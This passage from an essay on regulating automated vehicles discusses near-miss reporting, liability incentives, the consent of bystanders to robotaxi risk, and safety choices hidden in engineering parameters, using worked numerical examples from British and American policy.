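This weakness is partly a matter of law, which legislators can change. The UN rules require monitoring after launch, and the British Act lets the government demand data. Several industry respondents told the British government that they opposed reporting near misses, which they considered neither useful nor practical for judging automated driving. Other respondents wanted such reports to be compulsory, because they can warn of a problem before anyone is hurt. The companies are right that near misses are hard to compare with human driving, since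 nobody records most human near misses, but a regulator can still use the reports to notice that one fleet is getting worse.

Regulators may not be neutral, either. One of the three principles in NHTSA's framework for automated vehicles is to enable their commercial deployment. In the foreword to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, a British minister wrote of maintaining the country's position as a "global AI superpower". Such promotion is a good reason for Parliament to vote on the safety principles and for an independent body to investigate crashes. It doesn't make a government unfit to regulate the industry, and safer cars are one of the benefits the government hopes for.

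### Liability after a crash

Courts offer another check. A victim can sue without waiting for a regulator, and a court can order a company to hand over evidence it has kept from the public. The court also considers what happened to one person, which an average risk figure leaves out. Companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it.

How strong that reason is depends on what they expect to pay. Let D be the number of deaths that a precaution would prevent each year, A the average payment for a death and s the share of cases in which the company has to pay. A company that considers only these payments will take the precaution if its yearly cost C satisfies

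C < s · A · D.

In the earlier robotaxi fleet example, an extra sensor costs $8 million a year and prevents 0.4 deaths. If every victim's family wins its lawsuit and payments average $10 million, the sensor saves the company $4 million, so it won't pay for itself, even though ALARP would require it. Punitive damages or a damaged reputation could close the gap, but the gap widens if only half of the families win.

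Liability also comes too late for the first victims, and people who have been exposed to a risk but not hurt usually have nothing to sue for. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without first resolving who was at fault, and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible. This helps the victim but doesn't set a limit on risk in advance.

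Past court judgments do not provide a ready-made limit either. Some respondents in Britain noted that case law contains no absolute standard for careless driving. Others said that courts accept 1.6 seconds as a reasonable reaction time for a human driver, and wanted automated vehicles to react faster.

The difference matters in the example of the pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead. An automated car that reacts in 0.5 seconds can stop in time from 8.8 m/s. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react covers 14 m at that speed before braking, and so hits the pedestrian at full speed, perhaps without being at fault. If courts excused an automated car on the same basis, its developer could let it take three times as long to react without paying more in damages.

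### Consent

Unlike passengers, the pedestrians, cyclists and road workers who share a street with a robotaxi haven't chosen the risk it poses to them. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Later researchers disputed the figure, but few would deny that the distinction matters.

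Considering whether people agreed to a risk and benefit from it can reverse a judgement based on numbers alone. Under the minimum endogenous mortality criterion, the frequent rider's yearly risk of death in the example fleet, 2 × 10⁻⁵, is too high, while the average resident's risk as a bystander, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, is acceptable. But the rider agreed to the risk and gets a journey in return, so the bystander's much smaller risk may be harder to justify.

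Defenders of automated driving can reply that nobody asked pedestrians to consent to human drivers. If every resident had a veto, no new vehicle could use the roads, and people would keep dying in crashes that a safer fleet might prevent. A non-driver in Leicester similarly said that people allow human drivers some leniency and should give automated cars the same chance.

This is a good reply to the demand that every individual consent. But most people who endanger others by driving also face that danger themselves, and they benefit from being able to drive. A robotaxi company doesn't face the physical danger it creates. Non-drivers already get less in return for the risk than drivers do, and they get even less from a robotaxi service they can't afford or don't use.

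If individual consent is impossible, the public must decide together instead, and decide again if things go badly. To do that, people need to know the risks, and many don't know even the present ones. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey in which 92 percent of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Their average guess was less than half the official figure.

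Britain's plan meets this requirement better than the American federal system does, because Parliament has to approve the principles and ministers have to report on the results. In Austin, the Cybercab carried paying passengers before NHTSA examined the basis of its certificate, and residents still can't read Tesla's explanation. But Parliament will vote only on general statements such as "maintain safe margins".

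### Choices hidden in engineering parameters

Much of the accepted risk depends on numbers that such statements leave out. In the RSS example, one developer's car keeps 28 m behind another and a second developer's keeps 48 m, only because the developers make different assumptions about how hard the car in front might brake. Both could tell a minister that their cars maintain safe margins, although the developer using 28 m accepts more collisions.

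Changing a system's priorities can have the same effect without changing any number. No public body had to approve how Waymo's software ranked stopping for a school bus against not obstructing one, and the ranking probably looked like a technical detail until the police issued citations.

Regulators can't review every setting, because a modern driving system has too many and learned software doesn't store most of its behaviour in separate settings. They could require developers to disclose the few assumptions that most affect who gets hurt, such as reaction times, pedestrian speeds and the share of the risk allotted to each group. A developer could make any of these assumptions more cautious immediately, but would need approval to relax them. NHTSA's terms for exempted vehicles can be changed, so they already provide a way to do this for a small part of the industry.

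Someone would still have to choose the values. Nick Reed, who also worked on the British workshops, proposes in Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* (2023) that communities help determine the goals that guide a vehicle's behaviour, and that regulators then govern those goals. This is difficult because people tend to describe good driving in words such as "considerate", which have to be turned into quantities a car can use, such as a speed.

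The example of the parked vans shows how developers could put such a choice to the public. If one in ten pedestrians steps out only 5 m ahead, a fleet that passes vans at 7.6 m/s seriously injures about 10 pedestrians a year. At 9 m/s, it seriously injures about 27, and passengers save roughly 20 seconds on each kilometre of street lined with vans. People can judge whether those 20 seconds are worth 17 more serious injuries without understanding braking equations, but a passenger or a pedestrian would see only a car going slightly faster.
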